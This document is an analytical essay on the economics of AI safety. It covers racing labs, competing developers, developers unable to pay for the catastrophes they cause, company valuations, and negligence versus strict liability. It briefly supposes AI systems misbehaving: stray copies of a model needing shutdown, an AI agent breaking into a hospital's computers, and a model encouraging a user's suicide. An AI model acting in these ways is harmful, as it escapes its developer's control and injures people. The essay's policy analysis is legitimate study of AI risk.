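A 25 percent higher yield would reduce the risk by 12.0 percentage points if the labs kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls by 8.9 points. Across the three improvements, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain, so roughly two thirds to three quarters of it survives. When the yield doubles, racing labs reach the model's limit of 95 percent research, with the other 5 percent going to safety. Without that limit, which works like the upper bound on useful capability in Trammell's model, they might have canceled more of the gain.

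One reason so much of the safety gain survives is that speeding up takes a lot of computing power. In the model, a lab has to quadruple its research computing power to double its pace at a given level of capability. Raising research's share of computing power from 50 to 61 percent therefore shortens the takeoff period by only about a month. If labs could turn computing power into speed more easily, they would probably give up more of the safety gain.

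Better safety research can also slow a race down. If its yield is a quarter below the baseline, waiting achieves so little that labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 89.1 percent. Raising the yield to the baseline makes waiting more useful, so the labs cut capability research to 50 percent and the risk falls by 14.1 points. If they had been at 50 percent all along, the risk would have fallen by only 10.7 points. But as the yield rises further, the labs speed up again because less danger remains for an extra month of safety research to remove.

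### Percentage points and proportions

Doubling the yield reduces the risk by 31.0 percentage points in the race and 2.3 points under a common rule. The reductions are almost the same as a proportion of the original risk in each case, at 41 and 40 percent. The 25 percent improvement reduces the risk by 8.9 points in the race and 0.9 points under the rule, or 12 and 16 percent of the original risk.

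For society, the fall in risk in percentage points matters more than the proportional fall. If a catastrophe would cost $5,000 billion, doubling the yield lowers expected harm by $1,550 billion in the race and $115 billion under the common rule. The reduction is larger in the race because racing labs have much more risk to remove, not because they make better use of the research. Even with a doubled yield, their risk is more than seven times as high as it would be under the common rule with no improvement.

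However, these figures leave out what the labs gain by finishing sooner. Under the common rule, doubling the yield shortens the takeoff period from 69 months to about 40. Gan's formula for the labs' combined payoff counts both survival and delay. By that formula, the improvement is worth about 30 percent of everything the labs have at stake when they race, and 8 percent when they follow the rule. The labs still gain more from it when they race, but about four times as much instead of thirteen.

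The cases without a contest isolate the effect of the borne share better. When three labs each count a third of the danger, the risk starts at 11.8 percent, and doubling the yield of safety research cuts it by 4.7 percentage points. Under the common rule, which counts the labs' whole loss, the same doubling cuts the risk by 2.3 points. Both cuts are 40 percent of the starting risk. A smaller share therefore goes with a larger absolute payoff from better safety research, which is consistent with the claim.

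We can't make the same comparison for labs that compete for the prize but count the full danger of their own speed, because Gan doesn't vary the yield for them. Their risk starts at 33 percent. If doubling the yield reduced it by 40 percent, as in the other cases, the gain would be about 13 points, less than half the gain in the ordinary race. But that is a guess, since these labs might change their speed by a different amount.

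The size of the gain also depends heavily on the assumed 75 percent risk. Gan repeats the main analysis with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which the common rule cuts to 3.8 percent. Even a perfect safety method could then lower the risk in the race by only 25 percentage points. AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are lower still, at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, his model can't reproduce the baseline race, because labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without competition.

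In all these cases, the labs count only their own losses from a catastrophe. Even the common rule maximises their joint payoff and ignores harm to everyone else. Counting that harm would not change the labs' choices, but it would make every percentage point worth more and justify a slower common pace.

### Audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an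 independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

The accord originally had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

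Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own pace and gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits might still lead labs to put more effort into safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk in the race would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, even though the labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety share would cut the risk from 5.8 to 4.1 percent. The proportional reduction is again almost the same, at about 29 percent, but the risk falls by 21.4 percentage points in the race and by 1.7 under the common rule.

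This is a generous estimate of what audits could achieve through safety spending, since the accord doesn't require any company to spend five times as much. But audits could also help in other ways, such as by discovering that a system is dangerous before its developer releases it. Gan doesn't model monitoring or oversight, so his results don't show how well auditors would do this.

A voluntary pledge to slow down would achieve less than a large improvement in safety research. If one of the three labs cut its research to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would be 57 percent. Doubling the safety yield would lower the risk to 44 percent without any pledge, slightly below the 47 percent under a common rule allowing at most a year of delay.

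The labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. Gan treats this as an ideal case, because in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When developers choose their safety spending

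Gan fixes the labs' safety spending, so they can't cut it when safety research improves. The lone developer, which chose its own safety spending, did cut it when the price of safety fell, unless its share of catastrophe costs was very small. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers compete and also choose how much to spend on safety.

The simplest version has two equal developers. Each buys computing power at a price r (no longer a discount rate) and divides it between safety and performance. Each unit of computing power spent on safety adds A to the developer's safety level s, so a higher A means cheaper safety. The chance that the developer causes no disaster is s/(1 + s), which is 90 percent when s is 9. The prize is worth 1, and a disaster caused by either developer destroys it and costs each of them a further d. Safety and performance both rise in proportion to the computing power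 spent on them, and better performance doesn't make safety harder (α = β = 1 and θ = 0 in the paper's notation).

Each developer has a half chance of winning, so avoiding a disaster is worth ½ + d to it. The chance that neither developer causes a disaster is s/(1 + s) for one of them times s/(1 + s) for the other. If one developer raises its own s by a small amount, its own factor rises by 1/(1 + s)² per unit, so the combined chance rises by

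1/(1 + s)² · s/(1 + s) = s/(1 + s)³

One unit of computing power buys A units of s. The developer keeps spending until the benefit equals the price:

A · (½ + d) · s/(1 + s)³ = r

which gives

s/(1 + s)³ = r/(A(½ + d))

When this equation has two solutions, the relevant one has s above ½. At the lower solution, a small cut in one developer's safety would lead the other to cut its own by more, and both would move towards zero safety.

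Risk depends on A and ½ + d only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. For example, raising d from zero to ½ makes the developers exactly as safe as doubling A would. Similarly, a lone developer's final risk was c/(b · H), so halving the price of safety, c, had the same effect as doubling b, the share of catastrophe costs the developer bears.

With r = 0.01, doubling A from 1 to 2 has these effects on the chance of a disaster:

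| Borne loss (d) | Risk before | Risk after | Percentage-point fall | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4% | 20.0% | 8.4 | 29% |
| 4.5 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 29% |

As in Gan's model, the risk falls by about the same proportion whatever share of the loss developers bear, and by more percentage points when they bear less. The proportions are similar partly because of the formula. When s is large, the risk is roughly proportional to one over the square root of A(½ + d), so doubling A cuts the risk by about 29 percent whatever its starting level.

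If the developers with d = 0 had kept spending the same amount on safety, their risk would have fallen to 16.0 percent. They instead spend 23 percent less, so about two thirds of the improvement survives. A similar fraction survives in Gan's model, but his labs lose the rest by racing faster rather than by cutting safety spending.

Developers would cut their spending even without competition. A lone developer with the same prize, the same costs and d = 0 would reduce its risk from 10 to 7.1 percent, compared with 5.3 percent if it kept its spending the same, so about 62 percent of the improvement survives. In this model, competition makes the initial risk much higher but doesn't reduce the share of the improvement that survives.

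Competition does lead developers to waste some money. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post on the same contest, shows that developers spend more on performance when safety becomes more productive, because a disaster is then less likely to destroy the prize they are competing for. In the example with d = 0, each developer's spending on performance rises from 17.9 to 20.0 percent of the prize. This increase is larger than what it saves on safety, yet each still wins half the time. If better performance also made safety harder to achieve, the extra spending would also increase the danger.

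There is again a threshold when A is very low. With d = 0 and r = 0.01, equal developers spend on safety only if A is at least 0.16. Below that, both spend nothing, because neither has reason to protect a prize that the other will probably destroy. Doubling A from 0.06 to 0.12 would therefore leave disaster certain.

### If developers could leave the race

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers can't enter or leave the contest. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, another post about the model, contrasts this with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that knows it can't win stays out and so poses no danger. The difference matters most when developers have a lot to lose.

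At d = 4.5 and A = 1, each developer expects to lose 0.38 overall. Suppose one could leave and cause no disaster itself, but would still lose 4.5 if the other caused one. With no rival, the remaining developer would spend almost nothing on performance and run a 4.3 percent risk of disaster. Leaving would therefore reduce a developer's expected loss to 0.19, so one of them would leave.

If safety becomes four times as productive, staying in a two-developer race costs each developer 0.07 and leaving costs 0.10, so both stay. The risk is 4.5 percent, slightly higher than before the improvement. With one developer, it would have fallen to 2.1 percent. As with the $25 billion project, cheaper safety brings in a developer that had stayed out because of the danger, and here its entry cancels the whole gain in safety.

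### When developers bear different losses

Increasing the loss one developer would bear in a catastrophe can make both developers safer. In an example from *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, the developer with more to lose spends more on safety, and its rival also becomes a little safer because it no longer has to spend as much to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues find that it is often better to subsidise computing power for the developer with less to lose, even though the one with more to lose is more likely to spend the subsidy on safety. If the more cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival may cut safety to stay competitive, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for that. Subsidising the rival instead gives it less reason to cut safety, and the cautious developer won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

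The result depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and on whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the winner. It is about computing power that developers can use for either safety or performance, so it may not apply to a method that helps only with safety. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them in general.

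A large enough subsidy to either developer drives the risk towards zero, as long as the developers would lose something beyond the prize in a disaster. The other developer can then barely compete, so the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the leader would have a reason to keep improving it even after its rival had fallen behind.

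### Dividing the same resources among more firms

The number of competitors also affects how they use the resources that cheaper safety frees up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries with the same total resources but different numbers of firms. With more firms, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

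They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at this critical number of firms. UChicago Harris explains that with fewer firms, extra resources may improve safety because the firms can spend more on both safety and capability. In a crowded market, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A safety method that saves staff time and computing power also leaves firms with more to spend, so it might lead to more safety work in a small market and faster development in a crowded one. This is an inference, because the model varies firms' resources rather than the amount needed for safety.

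Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model also provides an argument for a publicly funded AGI project that puts safety first, since private firms would respond by becoming more cautious.

Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of labs, even though each new lab in his model brings its own computing power. The risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. For these figures, he assumes that adding labs doesn't increase the industry's total danger at a given pace, so the whole rise comes from the labs' behaviour. With each additional lab, every lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival from which it can take the prize.

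Polborn, by contrast, finds that replacing two equally eager developers with five would lower the risk from 6.7 to about 4.5 percent in his mild contest. Additional developers add no danger of their own if they match the others' restrictions. Each developer also gains less from loosening its restrictions slightly, because with more rivals a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins.

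## How much of a worldwide catastrophe does a developer bear today?

The models so far took the developer's share of a catastrophe's cost as given. For a real company the share has an upper limit, because a company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of damage. A court can order the person to pay the full amount but can collect only $30,000, so the person has no more reason to be careful than if the accident did $30,000 of damage.

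Economists call someone in this position *judgment-proof*: unable to pay the full damages owed, so that losses beyond their assets do not deter them. If a company's assets are worth Y and a catastrophe would cost everyone a larger amount H, then

b ≤ Y/H

Shavell separates two effects of this limit. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it could never lose more than that $100 million. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, companies that must pay for any harm they cause take no precautions if their assets are below a certain level. Above that level, companies with more assets take more precautions.

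The limit also weakens a developer's reason to contain a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and a method for shutting down stray copies of its model would limit the damage to $10 trillion. The method is worth $900 billion to society in expectation but nothing to the developer's owners, who would lose their full $1 trillion either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, which would then have no financial reason to prevent further harm.

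### What Anthropic and OpenAI could lose

Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* put Anthropic's market value at $1.27 trillion on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Anthropic had raised money that May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, which is still private, raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

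For each of three harms, the table shows the largest share that each company could bear. The last column counts only Anthropic's cash, roughly $250 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites $131 billion on hand in the October prospectus, and *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the $119.5 billion raised since, before expenses.

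| Total harm (H) | Anthropic, market value | OpenAI, private valuation | Anthropic, cash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| $100 trillion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The largest share of a catastrophe that a developer can bear changes with its stock price. Within two weeks of the listing, Anthropic's shares had fallen as low as $73.85 and then closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Between those prices, the company's value rose from about $1.0 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Its largest possible share of a $100 trillion catastrophe therefore rose from 1.0 to 1.4 percent in a few days, although its models had become no more or less dangerous.

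A court could collect far less than a developer's market value. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and most of those would disappear if a catastrophe closed the company. Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. Suppose the company failed, its suppliers claimed that whole sum, and victims claimed $1 trillion. If both groups shared $250 billion in proportion to their claims, victims would get about $132 billion, or 13 percent of what they were owed. They would probably get more than that, because the suppliers could reduce their losses by renting some of the computers to someone else. Insurance might also add to what victims receive, although Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single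 insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

Lost market value still deters owners, even when nobody can collect it. An investor with $1 million of Anthropic shares loses the same amount whether the money goes to victims or vanishes. Market value is therefore a better guide to how careful owners want the company to be, while the company's cash is a better guide to how much victims would get. After a small accident, owners might lose more than the damage, since a 0.8 percent fall in Anthropic's share price costs them about $10 billion.

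However, as in Tan's race, the threat of losing this value doesn't restrain a developer that expects a rival to cause the same loss anyway.

The figures in the table also assume that everyone knows who caused the harm. DuPont, a chemical company, polluted for years and eventually paid around $1 billion. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* uses internal documents that came out at trial and concludes that polluting was rational for DuPont given the chance of being caught, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. A developer that could pay for a $10 billion harm, but expects victims to trace only one such harm in five to it, has a share of 20 percent.

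### Would developers protect themselves?

Money may be the wrong measure of what a developer has to lose in a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Developers and their families would die too, so perhaps they already have enough reason to prevent it. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US government agencies use, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. A developer could therefore want a great deal of safety without caring about strangers or future generations.

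Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), helps show how much risk a self-interested person would accept. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. They should stop using AI once the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk.

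How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If f is the factor by which consumption has grown, there are two cases:

- With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the multiple is 6 + ln f. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33 percent.
- If extra consumption loses its value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the multiple is 7f − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4.4 percent.

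Population size doesn't affect either answer, because it multiplies the gains and losses equally. So a self-interested developer with a tiny share of the total loss would still choose the same risk as everyone else if its share of the gains were equally tiny. This is the best argument that developers already take extinction fully into account.

But developers expect far more than an equal share of the gains. In the logarithmic case, someone who starts 55 times as rich as the average person would accept none of this risk, since their multiple is already 10. If AI would raise that person's consumption by 20 percent a year, they would accept a total risk of 39 percent. In the other case, they would accept no risk at either growth rate. People who hope that AI will cure diseases may accept still more risk. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about expected years of life would accept up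 to a 50 percent chance of immediate death if surviving meant living 80 more years. Jones also finds that people tolerate much larger extinction risks if AI would lengthen their lives.

A developer's losses in a worldwide catastrophe would include the lives of its employees and their families. According to Google Finance, Anthropic has about 5,000 employees. If each has four close relatives, 25,000 people have a direct personal stake, or about three in every million people alive. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $250 billion. That is a tiny part of the total loss, but adding it to a market value of $1.25 trillion would raise what the company has to lose by a fifth.

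This stake is much smaller in disasters short of extinction. A pandemic that killed 1 percent of the world's population would kill about 80 million people, but each employee would have roughly a 99 percent chance of surviving it. On the same assumptions, the expected loss of life among employees and their relatives would be valued at $2.5 billion.

Managers may care more about their own survival than shareholders want them to. A founder who owns 2 percent of a company pays only two cents of each dollar it spends on safety, but gets the full benefit of a lower chance of dying. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, so they may be able to spend more on safety than other shareholders want.

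On the other hand, the people who run AI companies aren't a random sample of the public. Those who find the odds unacceptable have probably turned down the job or left it, and those who remain may think the danger is small or the benefits enormous. Fear of death gives little protection if the people in charge don't expect a catastrophe to kill them. In Polborn's model, the developer most eager to win sets the risk for everyone.

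### Two models of partly borne harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society deciding how fast to adopt a new technology whose dangers it doesn't yet know. Society learns about the dangers over time, so gradual adoption is best. If the damage would be large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Firms that count only part of the damage adopt at the wrong pace, whatever their reason for ignoring the rest. One reason could be limited liability, which protects shareholders from losing more than they invested.

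A simplified example shows how the developer's share of catastrophe costs changes the payoff from safety research. Suppose a system would bring in $100 billion a year for two years, all of which goes to its developer. Wide use has a 10 percent chance of causing $2,000 billion of harm in the first year and ending the project. If the developer waits a year, a small trial reveals whether the system is dangerous.

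Releasing the system now has an expected value to society of 100 + 90 − 200, or −$10 billion. Waiting has an expected value of $90 billion. A developer with b = 0.3 counts only $60 billion of the expected harm, so it expects $130 billion from releasing now and doesn't wait. Any developer with b below 0.5 would do the same.

If safety research halves the chance that the system is dangerous, society's expected value from immediate release rises to $95 billion, the same as from waiting. The research is therefore worth $105 billion if the developer has a share of 0.3 and was going to release the system anyway, but only $5 billion if the developer has a share of 0.6 and was going to wait.

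Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) account for limited liability in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best outcome. But if tests are cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a system worth $30 billion, with a 10 percent chance of doing $500 billion of harm. The developer can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion and it releases the system. The expected harm to society is $50 billion, which is more than the system is worth, so the release leaves society worse off. Now suppose the government requires a $1 billion test that detects nine out of ten dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one. If the system fails, the developer withdraws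 it, because releasing it would cost the developer $100 billion. The chance of harm falls to 1 percent, and the expected harm that the developer ignores falls from $40 billion to $4 billion.

Testing helps because it removes most of the cases in which the developer couldn't pay. Liability is still necessary, since a developer that paid nothing would have no reason to withdraw a system that failed the test. The developer must also have enough to lose. A developer worth only $20 billion would release the system even after the test had shown it to be dangerous, because it would gain $30 billion and could lose at most $20 billion. This kind of test also can't help with a danger that appears only after release.

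### When a court shielded parent companies

Industrial pollution provides evidence that companies take less care when they bear a smaller share of the costs they cause. The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each, but a polluter that goes bankrupt may pay only part of the bill. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and recovered a fraction of it after the company filed for bankruptcy. Many polluting factories belong to subsidiaries, so when a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the amount the agency recovers can depend on whether it can collect from the parent company.

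In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Some regional courts had held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or were able to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly operated the polluting facility. The decision changed little in regions that already had a similarly narrow rule. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared factories in the two groups of regions before and after the decision, including factories that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies.

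Over the next five years, factories in the affected regions released about 5 to 9 percent more toxic pollution into the ground than the comparison group. They also took 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-control measures that changed the production process, such as modifying equipment. (The data count measures taken, not money spent.) Akey and Appel found no change in measures that involved operating practices, such as better record keeping, and no significant change in output or employment. Factories seem to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more.

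The increase was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. The second pattern may be relevant to AI companies, which pay staff partly in stock options. An option gains value when the share price rises, but its value can't fall below zero. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) counts almost 1.8 billion Anthropic shares that people could acquire by exercising options, compared with 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the planned offering.

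The ruling had an effect of 5 to 9 percent even though, for most parent companies, it changed only what they would pay in the unlikely event of a subsidiary's bankruptcy. The gap between a $1 trillion AI accident and a $100 trillion one is far larger than that change. Landfill pollution is also a familiar and fairly predictable hazard, so we can infer little from the percentages about how AI developers would respond.

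### Which dangers would a developer pay to reduce?

In the earlier model of a developer that buys its own safety, the developer buys some only if b · H · p0 is greater than the price of a unit, c. Once a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth, b · H can't exceed Y. If the owners would lose everything, the condition becomes

p0 > c/Y

and a developer that meets it ends up with a risk of c/Y. The size of the catastrophe no longer matters to the developer. What matters is how likely the catastrophe is and how much the company is worth.

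Take a company worth $1,250 billion, close to the value of Anthropic or OpenAI, and the earlier illustrative price of $10 billion per unit. The company buys safety only if the initial risk is above 0.8 percent. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, society would want it to start buying at 0.01 percent. The table shows what happens when the price halves:

| Initial risk (p0) | Risk at old price | Risk at half price | Society's gain |
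|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.4% | $413 billion |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | $401 billion |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | $99 billion |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 |

A company that bore the whole $100 trillion loss would already have cut a 20 percent risk to 0.01 percent, so halving the price of safety would gain society only about $40 billion. Today's largest developers would bear just over 1 percent of the loss, which is enough to make them buy some safety, but far too little. Cheaper safety therefore brings large gains for catastrophes that are both enormous and fairly likely.

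Developers probably fall below the threshold for worldwide catastrophes that they consider unlikely, such as one with a 0.2 percent chance. In that case, they would buy no safety until the price of a unit fell below $2.5 billion. But they could lose roughly the full amount in a $1 trillion accident, so they have about as much reason as society to prevent one, provided that they expect people to trace it to them. No one would have reason to spend $10 billion on a unit of safety just to prevent a $10 billion accident, although the same unit might be worthwhile if it also prevented larger disasters.

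Smaller companies would buy no safety at many more levels of risk. A start-up worth $5 billion would not pay $10 billion for a unit of safety, no matter how dangerous its system was. Even with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, it would buy some only if the price fell below $1 billion per unit.

A company's belief about the risk also affects how much safety it buys. Suppose the true initial risk of the $100 trillion catastrophe is 20 percent, but a company worth $1,250 billion believes it is 0.5 percent. At the old price, the company buys no safety. At half the price, it buys a little, and the true risk falls from 20 to 16 percent. If the company were instead convinced of the true risk, it would buy enough safety at the old price to cut that risk to 0.8 percent.

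## Can legal liability raise the developer's share?

A company's worth limits how much of a catastrophe's cost it can pay, and the law affects how much it expects to pay within that limit. When an AI system harms people who never dealt with its developer, they can seek compensation through a tort claim, a civil lawsuit over wrongful harm. The more of these claims a developer expects to lose, the larger its share b.

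### Strict liability and negligence

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. US courts apply strict liability to unusual dangers such as dynamite, and negligence to familiar ones such as driving. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some states may also treat AI models as products, which would bring in partly strict rules.

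One test of reasonable care is the *Hand rule*, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. Under this rule, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a safety test costs $80 million and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. The test prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it isn't negligent. If researchers bring the cost down to $40 million, skipping it becomes negligent.

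Under strict liability, cheaper safety makes it less expensive for the developer to prevent harm it would have to pay for. Under negligence, cheaper safety also raises the level of care that a court can demand.

### When does a developer obey the standard?

Take the lone developer that buys safety at a price of c per unit. By the Hand rule, it should keep buying until the risk is down to c/H. That takes

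x* = ln(p0 · H/c)

units. A developer that buys this many units owes nothing after a catastrophe, so its total cost is c · x*.

A developer that buys less would bear the fraction b of the harm if a catastrophe happened. Once it has decided to ignore the standard, its best choice is the one it would make under strict liability, which is to accept a risk of c/(b · H). It then buys x* + ln b units (fewer than x*, because ln b is negative) and has an expected loss of c. Its total cost is

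c · (x* + ln b + 1)

Obeying the standard costs no more than this if ln b is at least −1, or

b ≥ 1/e ≈ 37%

Making safety cheaper doesn't change which developers obey, because the price of safety cancels out. The total harm and the initial risk also cancel out, as long as reasonable care means buying at least one unit of safety.

With p0 at 20 percent and H at $5,000 billion, halving the price from $10 billion to $5 billion has these effects:

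| Share borne if liable (b) | Risk, strict liability | Risk, negligence | Society's gain, strict liability | Society's gain, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.1% | $24.6 billion | $24.6 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.4% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.1% | $26.1 billion | $24.6 billion |
| 0.3 | 0.67% → 0.33% | 0.67% → 0.33% | $30.2 billion | $30.2 billion |
| 0.1 | 2% → 1% | 2% → 1% | $58.0 billion | $58.0 billion |

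If the developer would pay half the harm (b = 0.5), obeying the standard costs the developer $46.1 billion at the old price of safety, and ignoring the standard costs $49.1 billion. The developer therefore obeys, and takes as much care as it would if it had to pay for all the harm. Cheaper safety then benefits society slightly less than under strict liability, because the developer was already taking more care. At b = 0.1, ignoring the standard costs only $33.0 billion, so the developer ignores it and the negligence rule has no advantage over strict liability.

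The 37 percent figure comes from the exponential formula. If the risk is instead p0/(1 + x), where extra safety helps less and less, the threshold is 25 percent.

The result also assumes that courts know what safety costs and how much risk it removes. If a court demands too much safety, developers may stop obeying. A developer with b = 0.5 will buy at most 0.31 units more than the ideal amount, and one with b = 1 at most one unit more.

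A lower standard can therefore work better when the developer can't pay in full. A company worth $1,250 billion can pay for only a quarter of a $5,000 billion harm. It would ignore a standard of 4.6 units, the ideal amount at the old price, and run a 0.8 percent risk. But it would meet a standard of 4.2 units, which would cut the risk to 0.3 percent.

Finally, the developer must still have something to lose in court after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would wipe out the company whatever a court decided, its owners would gain nothing from meeting the standard.

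### Proving the case

Under either rule, b depends on the chance that victims win. They must show that the developer's system caused the harm, and under negligence they must also show that the developer was careless. Suppose they can prove causation 60 percent of the time, and carelessness in half of those cases. A developer able to pay in full then has a share of 0.6 under strict liability and 0.3 under negligence. With safety at the old price, it runs a 0.33 percent risk under strict liability and 0.67 percent under negligence.

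It may be hard to prove that a developer was careless when even the developer doesn't fully understand how its AI system behaves. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current US law, not building the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution.

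Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. In the example above, this would bring the developer's share closer to 0.6. He also notes that negligence cases can uncover useful information, because victims have to investigate how the company made its decisions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of its own safety researchers.

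Proving causation is a separate difficulty, and a presumption of carelessness wouldn't help with it. Weil thinks that many AI harms will be easier to trace than the effects of greenhouse gases, because they will come from a specific system that a specific company trained or deployed. This seems right for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers and leaves records. It is less convincing for a pandemic in which investigators can't tell whether the culprit used an AI model, or whether a textbook would have worked as well.

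### Who gains from inventing a safer method?

In *The development of care technology under liability law*, Endres and Bertram (2006) studied how liability affects the invention of better precautions. In the bought-safety model, the effect depends on the liability rule. Halving the price of safety is worth $24.6 billion to society and the same amount to a developer that bears all the harm under strict liability. Under negligence, that developer gains only $19.6 billion. The other $5 billion is a reduction in expected harm, which a careful developer doesn't pay for under that rule.

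Under a negligence rule, a better safety method can even make the developer worse off. Suppose the danger is less likely, with an initial risk of 0.2 percent and an expected harm of $10 billion. At $10 billion per unit, safety isn't worth buying, so the developer buys none and owes nothing. If a better method lowers the price to $5 billion, reasonable care means spending $3.5 billion on 0.69 units. Society gains $1.5 billion, but the developer loses $3.5 billion. Under strict liability with b = 1, the developer would also have gained $1.5 billion.

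Ramakrishnan's related worry is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the developer has created evidence against itself. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and that governments also need to regulate AI before harm occurs.

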